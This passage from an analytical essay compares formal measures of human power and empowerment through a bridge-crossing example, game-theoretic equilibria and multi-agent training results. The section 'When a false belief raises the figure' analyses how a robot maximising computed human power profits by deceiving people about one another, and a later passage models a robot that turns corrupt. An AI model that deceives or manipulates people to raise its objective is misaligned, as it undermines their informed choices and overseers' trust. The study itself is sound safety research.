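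They also derive the way of combining goals, which they had mostly chosen by hand in 2025. If goals count equally and independently, and unreachable ones add nothing, power must be a function of a sum over goals. If reliable attainment is also preferred and equal delays leave rankings unchanged, each term must be a capability raised to an exponent ζ > 1. The logarithm follows from requiring that one person's power in two unrelated situations add up. They use other axioms to combine the power of several people.

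Heitzig and Potham have also added an axiom that at least one possible goal already holds in every state. This keeps power from going below zero and changes the bridge figures. Ana starts out not across, so the goal of not being across already holds. If she is sure that Ben will go but he waits, her power is log₂(1 + 0.25) = 0.32 bits, ignoring the discount, and her mistake reduces her power by 0.68 bits instead of 2. Her power is −1 again if goals concern only how things end, as Heitzig and Potham assume when they compare their measure with empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop the requirement, and in their version power falls without limit as the person's chance of reaching each goal approaches zero. They add that their results describe the modelled human, and hold for the real one only as far as the model is accurate.

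The definition no longer includes the worst-case step. The 2026 appendix still sketches a human model with beliefs about other people and softmax choices, but without the minimum. The robot's promises can now increase the person's power only through what the person believes about the robot. Proposition 9 covers a single, perfectly rational person who gives some probability to every action the robot hasn't ruled out. The robot can bind itself at the start to any policy without randomness, and the person's goals don't concern whether it does so. Under these conditions, according to the proposition, a robot that fully maximises human power can do no better than to promise at the start exactly what it would have done anyway.

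The proof starts from the fact that the promise doesn't change what the robot does, so any plan the person could have followed before would still work equally well. But the person now knows what the robot will do and can choose the best plan in response. Their chance of achieving each goal is therefore at least as high as before, and so is the robot's objective, which increases with each of those chances.

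"At least as well" can mean no gain. On the bridge with the delivery robot, a fully rational Ana who thinks the robot might wait already goes whenever she wants to cross. She has 1 bit of empowerment over how things end, with or without the promise. Under the 2025 rule she gained 0.68 bits from the promise, so dropping the minimum has weakened the robot's reason to make it. If Ana makes mistakes at β = 5 and thinks the robot is equally likely to wait or go, the promise raises her empowerment from 0.77 to 0.98 bits. The proposition doesn't cover cases with several people, where a promise to one of them also changes what the others expect.

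### When a false belief raises the figure

If a person's score depends on their beliefs, a robot can change the score by changing the beliefs. Heitzig and Potham constructed a case in 2025 in which it would pay to deceive. Two fully rational people each have one goal and choose whether to cooperate or defect. Their chances of success are:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
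| You cooperate | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| You defect | 1 | 1/6 |

Each person does best to cooperate if the other defects and to defect if the other cooperates. If both have correct beliefs and neither randomises, one defects and succeeds for certain while the other cooperates and succeeds a third of the time. In another equilibrium, both randomise and each succeeds half the time.

If the robot can choose what the two people believe about each other, it can convince each that the other will defect, and both then cooperate. Each expects a chance of 1/3 but gets 3/4. With ζ = 2, each person's power is 2 · log₂(3/4) = −0.83 bits. When one defects and the other cooperates, their powers are 0 and −3.17 bits. The robot's objective gives more weight to whoever has less power, so the robot prefers the deception. It would do so here even if it simply added the two powers.

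Heitzig and Potham say that the better result might justify the manipulation. They raise the concern again in 2026, without a formal analysis, and leave open whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they raise total human power. That defence depends on the measure capturing everything that matters about power, but in the same paper they advise against full maximisation because their metrics will almost certainly miss important aspects of it. The person who would have defected against a known cooperator is also worse off, with a three-in-four chance of success instead of certainty. The result lasts only while both people hold false beliefs, because either would defect on learning the truth.

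A robot can raise a person's computed empowerment by deceiving them even when there is no strategic dilemma. Suppose Ben tosses a coin to decide what to do, Ana knows this, and she chooses by softmax with β = 5. She picks the right action for her goal 92 per cent of the time, and her empowerment is 0.19 bits. If the robot tells her that Ben always waits, the right action looks better than it is, so she picks it 99 per cent of the time and her empowerment rises to 0.31 bits. The lie works because softmax assumes that people choose more carefully when more seems to be at stake. It would gain nothing if Ana were fully rational, because correct beliefs would already lead her to the best action for each goal. How far a robot would exploit such effects is an open question. In the one experiment that Heitzig and Potham report, a simulated robot learned in all five runs to fetch a key, unlock a door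 and step out of the way, but that world contained only one human, who had no other people to hold false beliefs about.

Goals can be influenced too. The forum post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that it is very hard to draw a principled line between good advice and manipulation when someone's goals change. Since Heitzig and Potham's sum runs over all possible goals, a robot that talked Ana out of wanting to cross would not change her computed empowerment. Beliefs about other people are easier to protect from manipulation, because Ben will either wait or go, so a belief about what he will do can be right or wrong.

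Heitzig and Potham therefore suggest a penalty on the divergence between what people believe about each other and what the robot's model predicts. This would also give the robot a reason to share its predictions. The penalty would protect people only to the extent that the model is accurate, because a robot with a wrong model would gain by spreading its error. The usual divergence measures also grow very slowly near zero, so telling Ana that Ben waits 52 per cent of the time when he waits 50 adds almost nothing to the penalty but still slightly raises her computed empowerment. In the bridge example, the penalty would make the robot's lie smaller but wouldn't remove its reason to lie.

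## Assuming that other people resist

Predictions of Ben's behaviour can be wrong, and a robot may have reasons to distort them. An analyst who wants to avoid relying on them can ask how much influence Ana keeps whatever Ben does. In *Economy and Society*, which appeared after his death in 1920, the sociologist Max Weber defined power in a similar spirit, as the chance of carrying out one's own will even against resistance. For empowerment, the analyst computes Ana's capacity under every policy that Ben could follow and takes the lowest value:

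worst-case empowerment = min over π_B of max over p(a) of I(A; S)

This formula departs from Weber in two ways. First, unlike Weber's definition, it does not refer to a person's will. If Ben only wants to stop Ana from crossing, he goes every time, but that leaves her full-state empowerment at 1 bit, so he would have to behave differently to lower it. Second, Weber did not specify how strong the resistance must be, whereas the formula allows Ben any policy.

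### Who moves first

Taking the minimum specifies what Ben is trying to do, but not what he knows when he chooses. On the bridge with the full-state sensor, Ana has either all the influence she could have or none, depending on what Ben knows.

Suppose Ben moves first and Ana sees his move. If he goes, she can let him across by waiting or stop him by going too. If he waits, she can cross or stay. Either way she chooses between two distinguishable results, so her empowerment is 1 bit and Ben can't reduce it. She can also plan before she knows his move, since copying it ensures that nobody gets across and doing the opposite ensures that somebody does.

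If both move at once, Ben's best policy is to toss a coin, which limits Ana to 0.5 bits, as calculated earlier. To see that he can't push her any lower, let Ana toss a coin too and let Ben go with some probability p. Nobody gets across with probability ½, Ana does with probability (1 − p)/2, and Ben does with probability p/2. The entropy of the outcome is 1 + h(p)/2. Once we know Ana's action, only Ben's choice is uncertain, which leaves h(p). The mutual information is therefore

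I = 1 + h(p)/2 − h(p) = 1 − h(p)/2

Since h(p) is at most 1, this is never below 0.5. Ben can hold Ana to half a bit by tossing a coin, and she can guarantee herself that much by tossing one too. Neither would gain by learning the other's probabilities in advance, as long as they don't see the move itself. By the minimax theorem, such a balance exists in any finite example with simultaneous moves, because mutual information is concave in Ana's probabilities and convex in the channel that Ben's probabilities produce.

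If Ben moves after seeing what Ana does, his strategy is a rule that assigns a reply to each of her choices. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) describes a later mover this way. Ben has four such rules: always go, always wait, copy Ana, or do the opposite. If he copies her, nobody ever gets across and she has 0 bits, but she has 1 bit under each of the other three rules.

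| When Ben chooses | Ana's figure, full-state sensor | Ana's figure, own-outcome sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Before Ana, and she sees his move | 1 | 0 |
| At the same time | 0.5 | 0 |
| After Ana, having seen her move | 0 | 0 |

With the own-outcome sensor, Ben can simply go every time. Ana then never gets across, and seeing his move in advance doesn't help her.

Ana's worst-case figure never rises as we move down the table, because she first loses information about Ben's move and he then gains information about hers. Which row applies depends on the situation. A planner who fixes the position of a barrier a year in advance moves before Ana, while a guard who watches her approach moves after her. An analyst who reports a worst case without giving the order of moves leaves the assumption incomplete.

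### What a person can force and what they can secure

Around 1960, Robert Aumann and Bezalel Peleg introduced two related concepts for groups of players in a game. A group is alpha-effective for a set of outcomes if it has a joint strategy that guarantees an outcome in the set whatever the others do. It is beta-effective if it can guarantee an outcome in the set when it chooses its joint strategy after learning the others' strategy. Hervé Moulin and Peleg later defined the effectivity function, which lists the sets for which each group is effective. Pauly (2001), in *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*, used the alpha version to describe power in voting procedures and in games with several stages. He points out that such a list shows what groups can achieve regardless of what they prefer, which is also the aim of empowerment.

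Ana can force Ben to stay on his side of the bridge by going, and she can stay on her own side by waiting. She cannot guarantee that nobody gets across, or that somebody does. She is beta-effective for both events, because once she knows Ben's move, she can copy it so that nobody gets across or do the opposite so that somebody does. Ana is beta-effective for an event exactly when Ben is not alpha-effective for its opposite. Alpha- and beta-effectiveness therefore differ only for events that Ana cannot force and Ben cannot prevent.

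*Beyond Ability* (Wang, 2026) sorts a group's position on any statement into four categories, depending on whether the group can force the statement, its negation, both or neither. Ana can force the negation of "Ana gets across" but not the statement itself, a position Wang calls Adverse Determination. Neither Ana nor Ben alone can force "somebody gets across" or its negation, a position Wang calls Full Inability. Wang's example is Matching Pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin and one of them wins if the sides match. Neither player alone can force a match or a mismatch, but together they can force either. The bridge example has the same structure, because somebody gets across exactly when Ana's and Ben's choices differ.

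Alpha and beta are equal if the players take turns and see every move. Van Benthem, Bezhanishvili and Enqvist, in *A New Game Equivalence, its Logic and Algebra*, state the corresponding theorem for two-player games with perfect information. Whenever one player cannot force a set of outcomes, the other can force the outcome to lie outside it. Games with hidden moves need not have this property. The 0.5 in the middle row of the table comes from such a game, in which neither person sees the other's move before choosing.

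These concepts help explain when a worst-case figure is zero. Van Benthem and colleagues use "basic power" for the set of outcomes that remain possible when a player follows a particular strategy. Ana's basic powers are "nobody or Ana" if she goes and "nobody or Ben" if she waits. "Nobody" is in both sets, so if Ben moves last, he can always bring it about, and her action makes no difference. If Ben moves last and nothing happens by chance, Ana's empowerment is zero exactly when some outcome remains possible whatever she does. If two of her actions lead to sets with no outcome in common, she can determine whether some event happens, so she has at least 1 bit of empowerment however Ben resists.

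The logic of forcing does not capture some intermediate cases. Suppose Ana can close one of three roads, Ben then takes one of the other two, and the sensor records which road he takes. Ana cannot force him onto any particular road, and any two of her actions leave a road in common. Ben resists best by choosing at random between the two open roads. If Ana closes each road with equal probability, he is equally likely to end up on each, so the entropy of the outcome is log₂ 3 bits. Knowing which road she closed leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so her empowerment is log₂ 3 − 1 ≈ 0.58 bits. If Ben always took the lowest-numbered open road, Ana could determine whether he took road 1 or road 2, and her empowerment would be 1 bit.

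Worst-case empowerment also doesn't reflect what a person chooses to leave to others. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers* (2026) compares two scenarios. In one, a robot can control a gate directly or delegate the decision to a second robot. In the other, no action of the first robot leaves the decision open in this way. Every group has the same alpha powers in both scenarios. If the sensor reads only whether the gate is open, the first robot's worst-case empowerment is also the same in both, because being able to open and shut the gate already gives it 1 bit.

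### Ben as a jammer

Information theorists study the same problem as communication over a line that somebody may be disturbing. Around 1960, David Blackwell, Leo Breiman and Aram Thomasian analysed two versions. In a compound channel, the line is one of several known types and stays the same throughout, but the sender and receiver don't know which type it is. In an arbitrarily varying channel, the type can change with every signal, in whatever order is worst for the sender.

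Suppose Ana and Ben meet at the bridge every day and the sensor records the full state. If Ben must pick one action and repeat it forever, the bridge is a compound channel with a capacity of 1 bit a day. Ana can go on the first day, and the outcome shows whether Ben always goes or always waits. From then on, an observer can tell her choice from each day's outcome. If Ben can change his action daily, the bridge is an arbitrarily varying channel, and its capacity depends on whether Ana and the observer share a secret.

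Suppose Ana and the observer share no secret. They agree on a list of messages, each a long sequence of goes and waits, and Ben knows the list but not which message Ana has picked. He can pick another message from the list and do the opposite of what it prescribes each day. On days when his message and hers prescribe the same action, somebody gets across and the result reveals that action. On the other days nobody does. The observer would see the same results if Ana had sent Ben's message and Ben had picked hers, so the observer can't tell which of the two she sent, and the capacity is zero. If Ana and the observer share a secret key that determines which of many lists they are using, Ben can't imitate her in this way, and 0.5 bits a day is possible again. Imre Csiszár and Prakash Narayan proved in 1988 that if the capacity is positive with shared secrets, it is zero without them only if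 a jammer can imitate the sender in this way.

The half bit in the table therefore measures how strongly the outcome of one crossing depends on what Ana does when she chooses her action at random. Without a secret, she could not use that dependence to get a message past Ben, however long she tried.

### The harm that one deviating agent can do

Worst-case reasoning also leads to a measure of the power that other people have over Ana. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, used such a measure to train teams of artificial agents that a single faulty or hostile member can't easily ruin. Their 1-step adversarial power is the amount by which one agent could reduce another's expected reward by acting against it for a single time step, after which everybody returns to their usual policies:

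power of j over i = U_i(π) − min over a_j of U_i(a_j now, π afterwards)

U_i is agent i's expected reward and π is everybody's policy. Suppose Ana gets a reward of 1 for crossing. If under π she crosses while Ben waits, Ben's power over her is 1. If Ben's policy is to go every time, she gets nothing anyway and his power over her is 0, because the measure compares the worst that Ben could do with what he already does. Li and Dennis don't claim to define power in general. They say they wanted something an algorithm could reduce.

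Each agent in their scheme maximises its reward minus λ times the other agents' power over it. In their example game, an agent can play a vulnerable action worth 3, which an attacker can reduce to 0, or a protected action worth 2 whatever the other does. The vulnerable action scores 3 − 3λ and the protected one scores 2, so an agent prefers protection when λ is above ⅓. A larger version has five sensible actions worth between 3 and 1, and those worth less also lose less in an attack. With their payoffs, the best action changes at λ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.67 and 1, so the agent gradually becomes more cautious as λ increases.

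The weight λ can be read as a probability. If an attacker takes over the other agent's move with probability λ, the expected reward in a game with one step is

(1 − λ) · U + λ · U_attacked = U − λ · (U − U_attacked)

which is the reward minus λ times the power. Li and Dennis use this to prove that a team can always reach a state in which every agent balances reward and power as well as it can, given the others' policies. Nash's theorem doesn't apply directly, because the power term depends on the policies themselves and not just on the actions. It does apply to the game with the random attacker, and Li and Dennis extend the argument to several steps by working backwards from the end.

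They also found that the penalty must apply in every situation that could arise, including those that arise only after an attack. If it applied only at the start, agents would stop limiting power after the first attack, because the model allows for one deviation, which would already have happened. For example, a team that had avoided a fragile assembly line would return to it right after one of its members failed.

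Li and Dennis trained teams with two methods. SBPR adds hostile moves to the training data with probability λ at each step. PRIM computes the power term at each step and subtracts it from the reward. They compared both with ordinary training in a cooking game based on the video game *Overcooked*. One agent could reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and a soup needed three ingredients of the same kind. There was a shared pot nearby, and each agent had a private pot further away. The most productive plan, with nine soups, was for one agent to use the shared pot and the other its private one, but the second agent then passed the shared pot and could spoil a soup by putting in the wrong ingredient. If both used their private pots, they made eight soups and neither could do this. The results for λ = 0.25, averaged over five runs, were:

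| Training | Team reward | Power over agent 0 | Power over agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| SBPR | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| PRIM | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |

The power figures are sums over all time steps, so they can exceed the reward. PRIM reduced power by about 60 per cent and reward by about 10 per cent, and that loss of reward is roughly the difference between nine soups and eight. Power varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 48 for agent 0 under ordinary training.

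In a variant with higher stakes, mixing the wrong ingredients caused an explosion with a penalty of 100,000 points, and λ was 0.0001. Under ordinary training, the power over each agent averaged more than 100,000, and PRIM reduced it to about 135 for a similar loss of reward. SBPR kept the full reward, but power averaged about 297,000 over one agent and 78,000 over the other. With one hostile move in 10,000 steps, its training data contained too few attacks for the agents to learn reliably. PRIM avoids this because it considers the attack at every step, but it needs a simulator that can return to an earlier moment and try the hostile move.

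These experiments cover only teams whose members share one reward, and an attacker who acts for a single step. For larger teams, Li and Dennis average the power that each of the other members has separately. This average misses harm that two or three members could do only by acting together.

### When everybody may unite

Worst-case empowerment has no such gap, since the minimum is taken over every combination of policies that other people could follow. But it has the opposite problem, because almost nobody has any power if everyone else may unite against them.

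If a committee of five decides by majority and a sensor reads the decision, Ana has 0 bits, because the other four can all vote yes and her vote then makes no difference. Any two members together also have 0 bits, and any three have 1 bit. In the second of the two locked rooms discussed earlier, Ana has 0 bits if the others stand in the doorway. A head of government has 0 bits if every official ignores their orders. A measure that gives a head of government and a prisoner the same value doesn't capture what people mean by power. Thomas Simpson raised the same difficulty for republican theories of freedom in 2017, arguing that they imply nobody can be free, because a large enough group could always gang up on anyone.

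Analysts usually want to compare people or policies, and they can't do that with a figure that is zero nearly everywhere. The zero may still be correct, since no individual is safe from everyone else acting together. The more useful responses to this problem each limit the resistance in some way.

### Limiting resistance by its cost

Resisting takes time, money and sometimes courage. In a 1962 article on the measurement of power, John Harsanyi argued that a measure should include both what it costs the powerful person to try to influence somebody and what it costs the other person to refuse. If Ben can refuse Ana's wishes only at great cost, her power over him is strong. Alvin Goldman's work on social power in the 1970s similarly made a person's degree of power depend on what it would cost them to get the outcome they want.

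We can account for the cost of resisting by taking the minimum only over policies whose cost to Ben stays within a budget. Suppose Ben doesn't want to cross and finds each trip onto the bridge a nuisance. With the own-outcome sensor and simultaneous moves, he will use the whole budget, so Ana's worst case is the figure already calculated for a Ben who goes that often. It is 0.76 bits if he is willing to go at most one day in ten, and it reaches 0 only if he is willing to go every day. The analyst can report the worst case for every budget instead of only the value with no limit. With the full-state sensor, the worst case stops falling at 0.5 bits, because Ben reduces Ana's empowerment most by going half the time.

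The result changes if Ben also wants to cross. Going every day is then his best way to get across, and it blocks Ana without his giving anything up, so her own-outcome figure is 0 however small his budget. But if the sensor is the full state and he moves last, he has to copy her to keep her at 0, so he never crosses and gives up a crossing on every day that she waits. A budget would protect Ana here, since few people would give up that much only to make her choices irrelevant.

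Empowerment was designed to be computed without knowing people's aims, but the cost approach requires the analyst to know Ben's aims, though not Ana's, because what resistance costs him depends on what he wants. If the analyst measures cost in money or hours instead, the same budget is trivial for a company and more than a neighbour can spend.

### Limiting resistance by rules

The analyst can also take the minimum over only the actions that other people are allowed to take. *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights* (Peleg, 1998) describes a constitution as a set of rights, their assignment to groups, and the distribution of power that follows from the assignment. Because the paper uses effectivity functions for this description, a right in its sense concerns what the holders can bring about.

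Suppose a sign at the bridge gives Ana priority, so that Ben must wait whenever she goes. If Ben obeys the sign, Ana crosses when she goes and stays when she waits, so she has 1 bit of empowerment over her own outcome. Ben has 0 bits in the worst case, even if Ana obeys the sign, because she may go every day. Without the sign, both have 0 bits in the worst case. If priority alternates daily, each has 1 bit on their own days and 0 on the others, an average of 0.5 bits.

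A promise has the same effect as a rule, except that the person who makes it gives up options voluntarily. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 measure applies this idea to a robot by assuming that people expect the robot to take the worst action it hasn't promised to avoid.

A worst case limited to lawful resistance is accurate only if people obey the law. If Ben ignores the sign, somebody has to enforce it, and the calculation assumes that the enforcers don't resist too. Assuming that people obey the law gives the head of government their power back, because officials must carry out lawful orders, but the figure then describes the formal power of the office. It would be the same for a government whose officials obey and one that is about to lose control of them.

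### Limiting resistance by its probability

Li and Dennis's λ suggests another way to limit the assumed hostility. The analyst gives hostility a small probability ε and otherwise uses a prediction of Ben's behavior. Suppose Ben normally waits and becomes hostile with probability 0.1. If the sensor is Ana's own outcome, a hostile Ben goes, so he goes one time in ten and her empowerment is 0.76 bits. The result is the same with the full-state sensor and a Ben who moves last, because a hostile Ben then copies her, which differs from waiting only when she goes.

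As in the example of the lamp at Ben's end of the bridge, the figure is higher if the state shows which Ben is there. It is then 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0 = 0.9 bits.

Heitzig and Potham propose a similar device in an appendix to their 2026 paper, but there the robot, not other people, may turn hostile. The robot's model of the world would include a chance, at each step, that it stops working, either permanently or for a while. They suggest that this chance should be greater than 1 − γ, where γ is the factor by which the robot discounts the future. With γ = 0.99, this means more than 1 per cent per step. This is meant to discourage the robot from making people dependent on it. The model could also include a chance that the robot becomes permanently corrupted, after which the sign of its objective flips and it tries to reduce human power. A robot that took this possibility into account would have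 a reason not to accumulate means that it could use against people if corrupted. Heitzig and Potham give the formulas for one setting of their parameters and report no experiments with either device.

The figure now depends on ε, and there may be no data from which to estimate ε for a hostile act that has never happened. It also depends on how many people it takes to block Ana. If any one of 100 strangers could do it, and each is hostile with a probability of 1 per cent independently of the others, at least one is hostile with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, and her figure is only 0.22 bits. If it takes ten of them, the chance under the same assumptions is less than one in ten million, and she has almost exactly 1 bit. But people who unite against somebody don't decide independently. They talk to each other, follow leaders and join once others have joined, so multiplying individual probabilities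 gives far too low a chance that they unite, which is the case the objection is about.

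## Assuming that other people pursue their own goals

Few people would walk onto a bridge just to stop a stranger from crossing. What they do there depends mostly on what they want for themselves, and the best-response assumption builds on this. It requires the analyst to know what each outcome is worth to each person. Suppose that getting across is worth 1 to Ana and to Ben, that staying put is worth 0, and that meeting in the middle is worth −1, because both lose time and have to back out. Ana's payoff comes first in each cell:

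| | Ben goes | Ben waits |
|---|---|---|
| Ana goes | −1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Ana waits | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Ana and Ben each do better to wait if the other goes, and to go if the other waits. Game theorists call this game Chicken.

### Who moves first

If Ben sees Ana's move before he chooses, he does the opposite, so she gets across when she goes and stays put when she waits. Her empowerment with the own-outcome sensor is then 1 bit.

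By symmetry, Ben has 1 bit if Ana moves second. But Ana and Ben can't both have 1 bit at the same crossing. If Ana moves first, she foresees that Ben will yield, so she goes. Ben then stays on his side whatever he does, so he has 0 bits. An analyst who gives each person 1 bit because the other would react sensibly is assuming that each moves before the other.

When Ben pursues his own goals, Ana gains one bit of empowerment by moving first and letting him see her move, because he has his own reasons to avoid a collision and she can leave that to him. She never gained this way when he was trying to reduce her empowerment. Thomas Schelling made this kind of commitment central to his theory of bargaining in 1960.

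### Three equilibria

If both choose at once, each has to act on what they expect of the other. The bridge then has three Nash equilibria:

- Ana goes and Ben waits, which gives her 1 bit and him 0.
- Ben goes and Ana waits, which gives her 0 bits and him 1.
- Both toss a coin. Going is then worth ½ · 1 + ½ · (−1) = 0, the same as waiting, so neither has a reason to change. Each has 0.32 bits.

These figures come from the fixed-policy formula, which holds the other person's equilibrium policy constant. Ben responds to what Ana tends to do, not to the probing distribution, which the analyst uses only as a test.

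In the coin-toss equilibrium, Ben's probability of going, p, must leave Ana indifferent between her actions, so it depends on her payoffs and not on his. If her payoff from a collision is −c, she is indifferent when (1 − p) − c · p = 0, which gives p = 1/(1 + c). Suppose Ana is frail and her payoff from a collision is −9, while Ben's is still −1. Ben now goes one time in ten. Ana has 0.76 bits of empowerment and Ben has 0.32, because a collision is worse for her. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a measure that doesn't depend on what a person wants, but under this assumption Ana's wants affect her empowerment through Ben's policy.

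### Picking an equilibrium

The same payoffs allow three answers, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing one of them.

People who meet at the bridge every day may have settled on a convention, for example that whoever comes from the north goes first. The figures are then 1 and 0, as with the priority sign. Nobody has to enforce the convention, because anyone who breaks it while the other person follows it ends up worse off. The payoffs don't determine which convention people have, so the analyst has to observe which one they follow.

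Without a convention, one can ask which equilibrium is safer for people who are unsure what the other will do, a criterion John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called risk dominance. With the payoffs in the table, neither of the one-sided equilibria is safer than the other. But if Ana loses 9 in a collision, she must be more than 90 per cent sure that Ben will wait before going is worth it, while Ben need only be more than 50 per cent sure that she will wait. The safer equilibrium is then the one in which she waits, which lowers her empowerment to 0 bits. Under the coin-toss equilibrium, the same loss raises her empowerment to 0.76 bits. The result under risk dominance is surely closer to what people mean by power.

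De Luca (2025), in *Mapping Power Relations*, keeps only the efficient equilibria, those where no other equilibrium would make one person better off without making someone else worse off. This rules out the coin toss, which is worth 0 to both people. He averages over the two equilibria that remain, and mentions risk dominance as an alternative that might give different results.

Görlach and Motz (2024), in *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games*, suggest giving each equilibrium a probability, for instance an equal one. Averaging Ana's three figures then gives (1 + 0 + 0.32)/3 = 0.44 bits. If the analyst averages Ben's behaviour over the three equilibria, Ben goes half the time and Ana has 0.32 bits. The higher figure is right if the state shows which equilibrium the two are in, as with the lamp at Ben's end of the bridge.

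Görlach and Motz give an example in which the choice matters a great deal. A husband and wife each divide their time between paid work and housework, which benefits both. If the wife earns even slightly less than the husband, she does all the housework, because he would rather earn and benefit from her housework. Her bargaining power is then far below his. If their wages are exactly equal and the benefit of housework has a weight of 0.6 relative to the wage, they do 0.6 units of housework in total, and any division of it is an equilibrium. Her bargaining power at equal wages therefore depends on the probability the analyst assigns to each division.

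They measure a person's bargaining power by replacing her preferences with somebody else's and calculating how much the outcome changes by her original standards. They divide this by the change that would result if everybody had switched preferences together. On the bridge, if people choose the efficient outcome whenever they agree, Ana scores 1 in the equilibrium where she crosses and 0 in the one where Ben crosses, the same as her empowerment. In the coin-toss equilibrium she scores 0, because her expected payoff is 0 and, by her original preferences, would still be 0 if she wanted Ben to cross and let him. Her empowerment there is 0.32 bits because her action affects whether she gets across, although on average it brings her no benefit.

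### How Ben's aims change Ana's figure

So far Ben has cared only about his own payoff. De Luca represents a person's attitudes as a list of weights, one for each person's payoff, and the weights can be negative. Here Ben's own payoff has a weight of 1 and Ana's has a weight of w. If she goes, waiting is worth w to him and going is worth −1 − w, so he waits if w is above −½. If w is below −½, he goes whatever she does.

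If w is below −½, Ana has 0 bits of empowerment over her own outcome, whether Ben moves second or at the same time as her. This is the worst case from the discussion of resistance, and it arises whenever Ben values Ana's loss at more than half of an equal gain of his own, which is well short of pure hostility. If w is above −½ and Ben moves second, Ana has 1 bit, which is the best case.

Goodwill is less reliable if they move at the same time. Even if Ben cares about Ana as much as he cares about himself, his best choice is to go if he expects her to wait, so all three equilibria remain. Goodwill also doesn't help if Ben has his own view of what is good for Ana. If he believes that the far bank is dangerous for her, he may stand on the bridge every day out of kindness, which leaves her with 0 bits of empowerment.

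De Luca uses these attitudes to measure one person's power over another. Ben's power over Ana is the difference between her expected payoff when he cares only about helping her and when he cares only about harming her, divided by the full range of her payoff. She gets 1 if Ben is helpful and lets her cross, and 0 if he is hostile and she stays put. Her payoff ranges from −1, when both want the worst for her, to 1, when both want the best. Ben's power is therefore (1 − 0)/(1 − (−1)) = ½. A hostile Ben could not force −1 on her, because she gets that payoff only when she is also trying to harm herself. If the range started at 0, the lowest payoff she can guarantee herself, Ben's power would be 1.

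The same formula can measure people's power over their own payoff, and it can come out negative. In De Luca's example, a row player chooses U or D while a column player chooses L or R:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| D | 0, 2 | 2, 3 |

The row player always does better with U. The column player knows this and plays L, so the row player gets 1. A row player who wanted to do badly would choose D, the column player would answer with R, and the row player would get 2. With a range of 3, the row player's power over their own payoff is (1 − 2)/3 = −⅓. De Luca calls this the Self-Harm Paradox. Empowerment can't be negative, but it is affected too, because other people respond to the aims they think a person has. If Ben believes that Ana has no wish to cross, he goes, and her empowerment is 0.

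### When nobody knows the other people's aims

Analysts rarely know how much Ben cares about Ana, so one version of De Luca's measure averages over all the attitudes that other people could have. Ben's attitude is a point on a circle, and the point's coordinates are his weights on Ana's payoff and on his own. The average counts every point on the circle equally.

If Ana goes and Ben moves second, he yields for exactly half the points on the circle, whatever the payoffs are, because reversing both weights reverses his choice between yielding and blocking her. Averaging over the circle gives Ana 0.32 bits of empowerment, or 0.5 if the state shows Ben's attitude. This method improves on assuming that Ben picks actions at random, because the result doesn't depend on how many ways of going the analyst lists. But it is hardly realistic, because with half the attitudes on the circle, Ben wants to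 harm himself. If the analyst keeps only attitudes with a positive weight on Ben's own payoff, he yields in 65 per cent of cases, and Ana has 0.45 bits, or 0.65 if the state shows his attitude.

Averaging also gives influence to people who have none in the worst case, such as Ana on the committee of five. If each of the other four members independently votes for or against with equal probability, Ana's vote decides the outcome when they split two against two, which happens in 6 of 16 cases. Her empowerment is 0.375 bits if the state includes the others' votes and about 0.10 bits if it doesn't. The first value equals her Penrose–Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power. Görlach and Motz prove that averaging their measure over preferences gives this index in weighted voting games. If every number of supporters among the others is equally likely, the average is instead the Shapley–Shubik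 index, which is 0.2 for Ana.

In these averages, the analyst doesn't know Ben's goals, but Ana and Ben know each other's. In real encounters, people often don't know each other's goals either. Game theorists model this as a Bayesian game, in which each player has a private type, everybody knows how likely each type is, and players respond as well as they can given those probabilities. Stavrianos uses such games to define goal-based power among several agents.

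Suppose that 60 per cent of the people who might be at the other end are hostile and always go, and that the rest care only about themselves. Even if all the self-interested people waited, going would be worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 to Ana, so she waits. The self-interested people know this, so they go. Ana has 0 bits of empowerment when she and the other person move at the same time, although the self-interested 40 per cent would have yielded if they had seen her coming. If only 10 per cent are hostile, there is an equilibrium in which Ana goes, the self-interested people wait, and she has 0.76 bits.

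### Influence that depends on goodwill

When Ben moves second, Ana keeps her 1 bit of empowerment only while his attitude to her stays above −½. Philosophers disagree about whether an ability that depends on someone else's attitude is worth as much as one that nobody can withdraw. Pettit's *Capability and Freedom* (2001) discusses this question in a defence of the economist Amartya Sen, who holds that we should judge people's lives by what they are able to do and be.

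On Pettit's reading, Sen counts a person as free on some matter if their preference decides it, even when others do the acting, so doctors who follow an unconscious patient's wishes serve that patient's freedom. People must get what they want because they want it. In an example from Görlach and Motz, a lottery gives a player the whole cake nine times out of ten. On their measure that player has a power of zero, because the player's wishes don't affect the outcome.

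A person's preference must also decide the outcome whatever that preference is. Otherwise, prisoners could free themselves by learning to like prison. Empowerment meets this condition, because someone who can bring about only one outcome has 0 bits of empowerment, however much they like that outcome.

Pettit adds a condition that Sen did not state: the preference must decide the outcome without depending on anybody's favour. His argument parallels the one about prisoners. If an ability that depends on favour were enough for freedom, people could free themselves by flattering whoever has power over them. The best-response figures for the bridge imply just that. If Ana brings Ben a cake every morning and his weight on her payoff increases from −0.6 to −0.4, her empowerment rises from 0 to 1 bit.

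Pettit's main example is an oil-rich ruler who decides on a whim to give his poor subjects food, teachers, transport and medical care, and doesn't mind if they decline any of it. They can choose whether to live well, but only because he happens to wish it. Pettit holds that they lack real capability, however likely the ruler is to continue. Such dependence doesn't require ill will. *A mathematical theory of power* (2024) describes a "Lutheran Game" in which God chooses and Man has no choice to make, and it assigns God total potential power over Man even though God is indifferent between the options.

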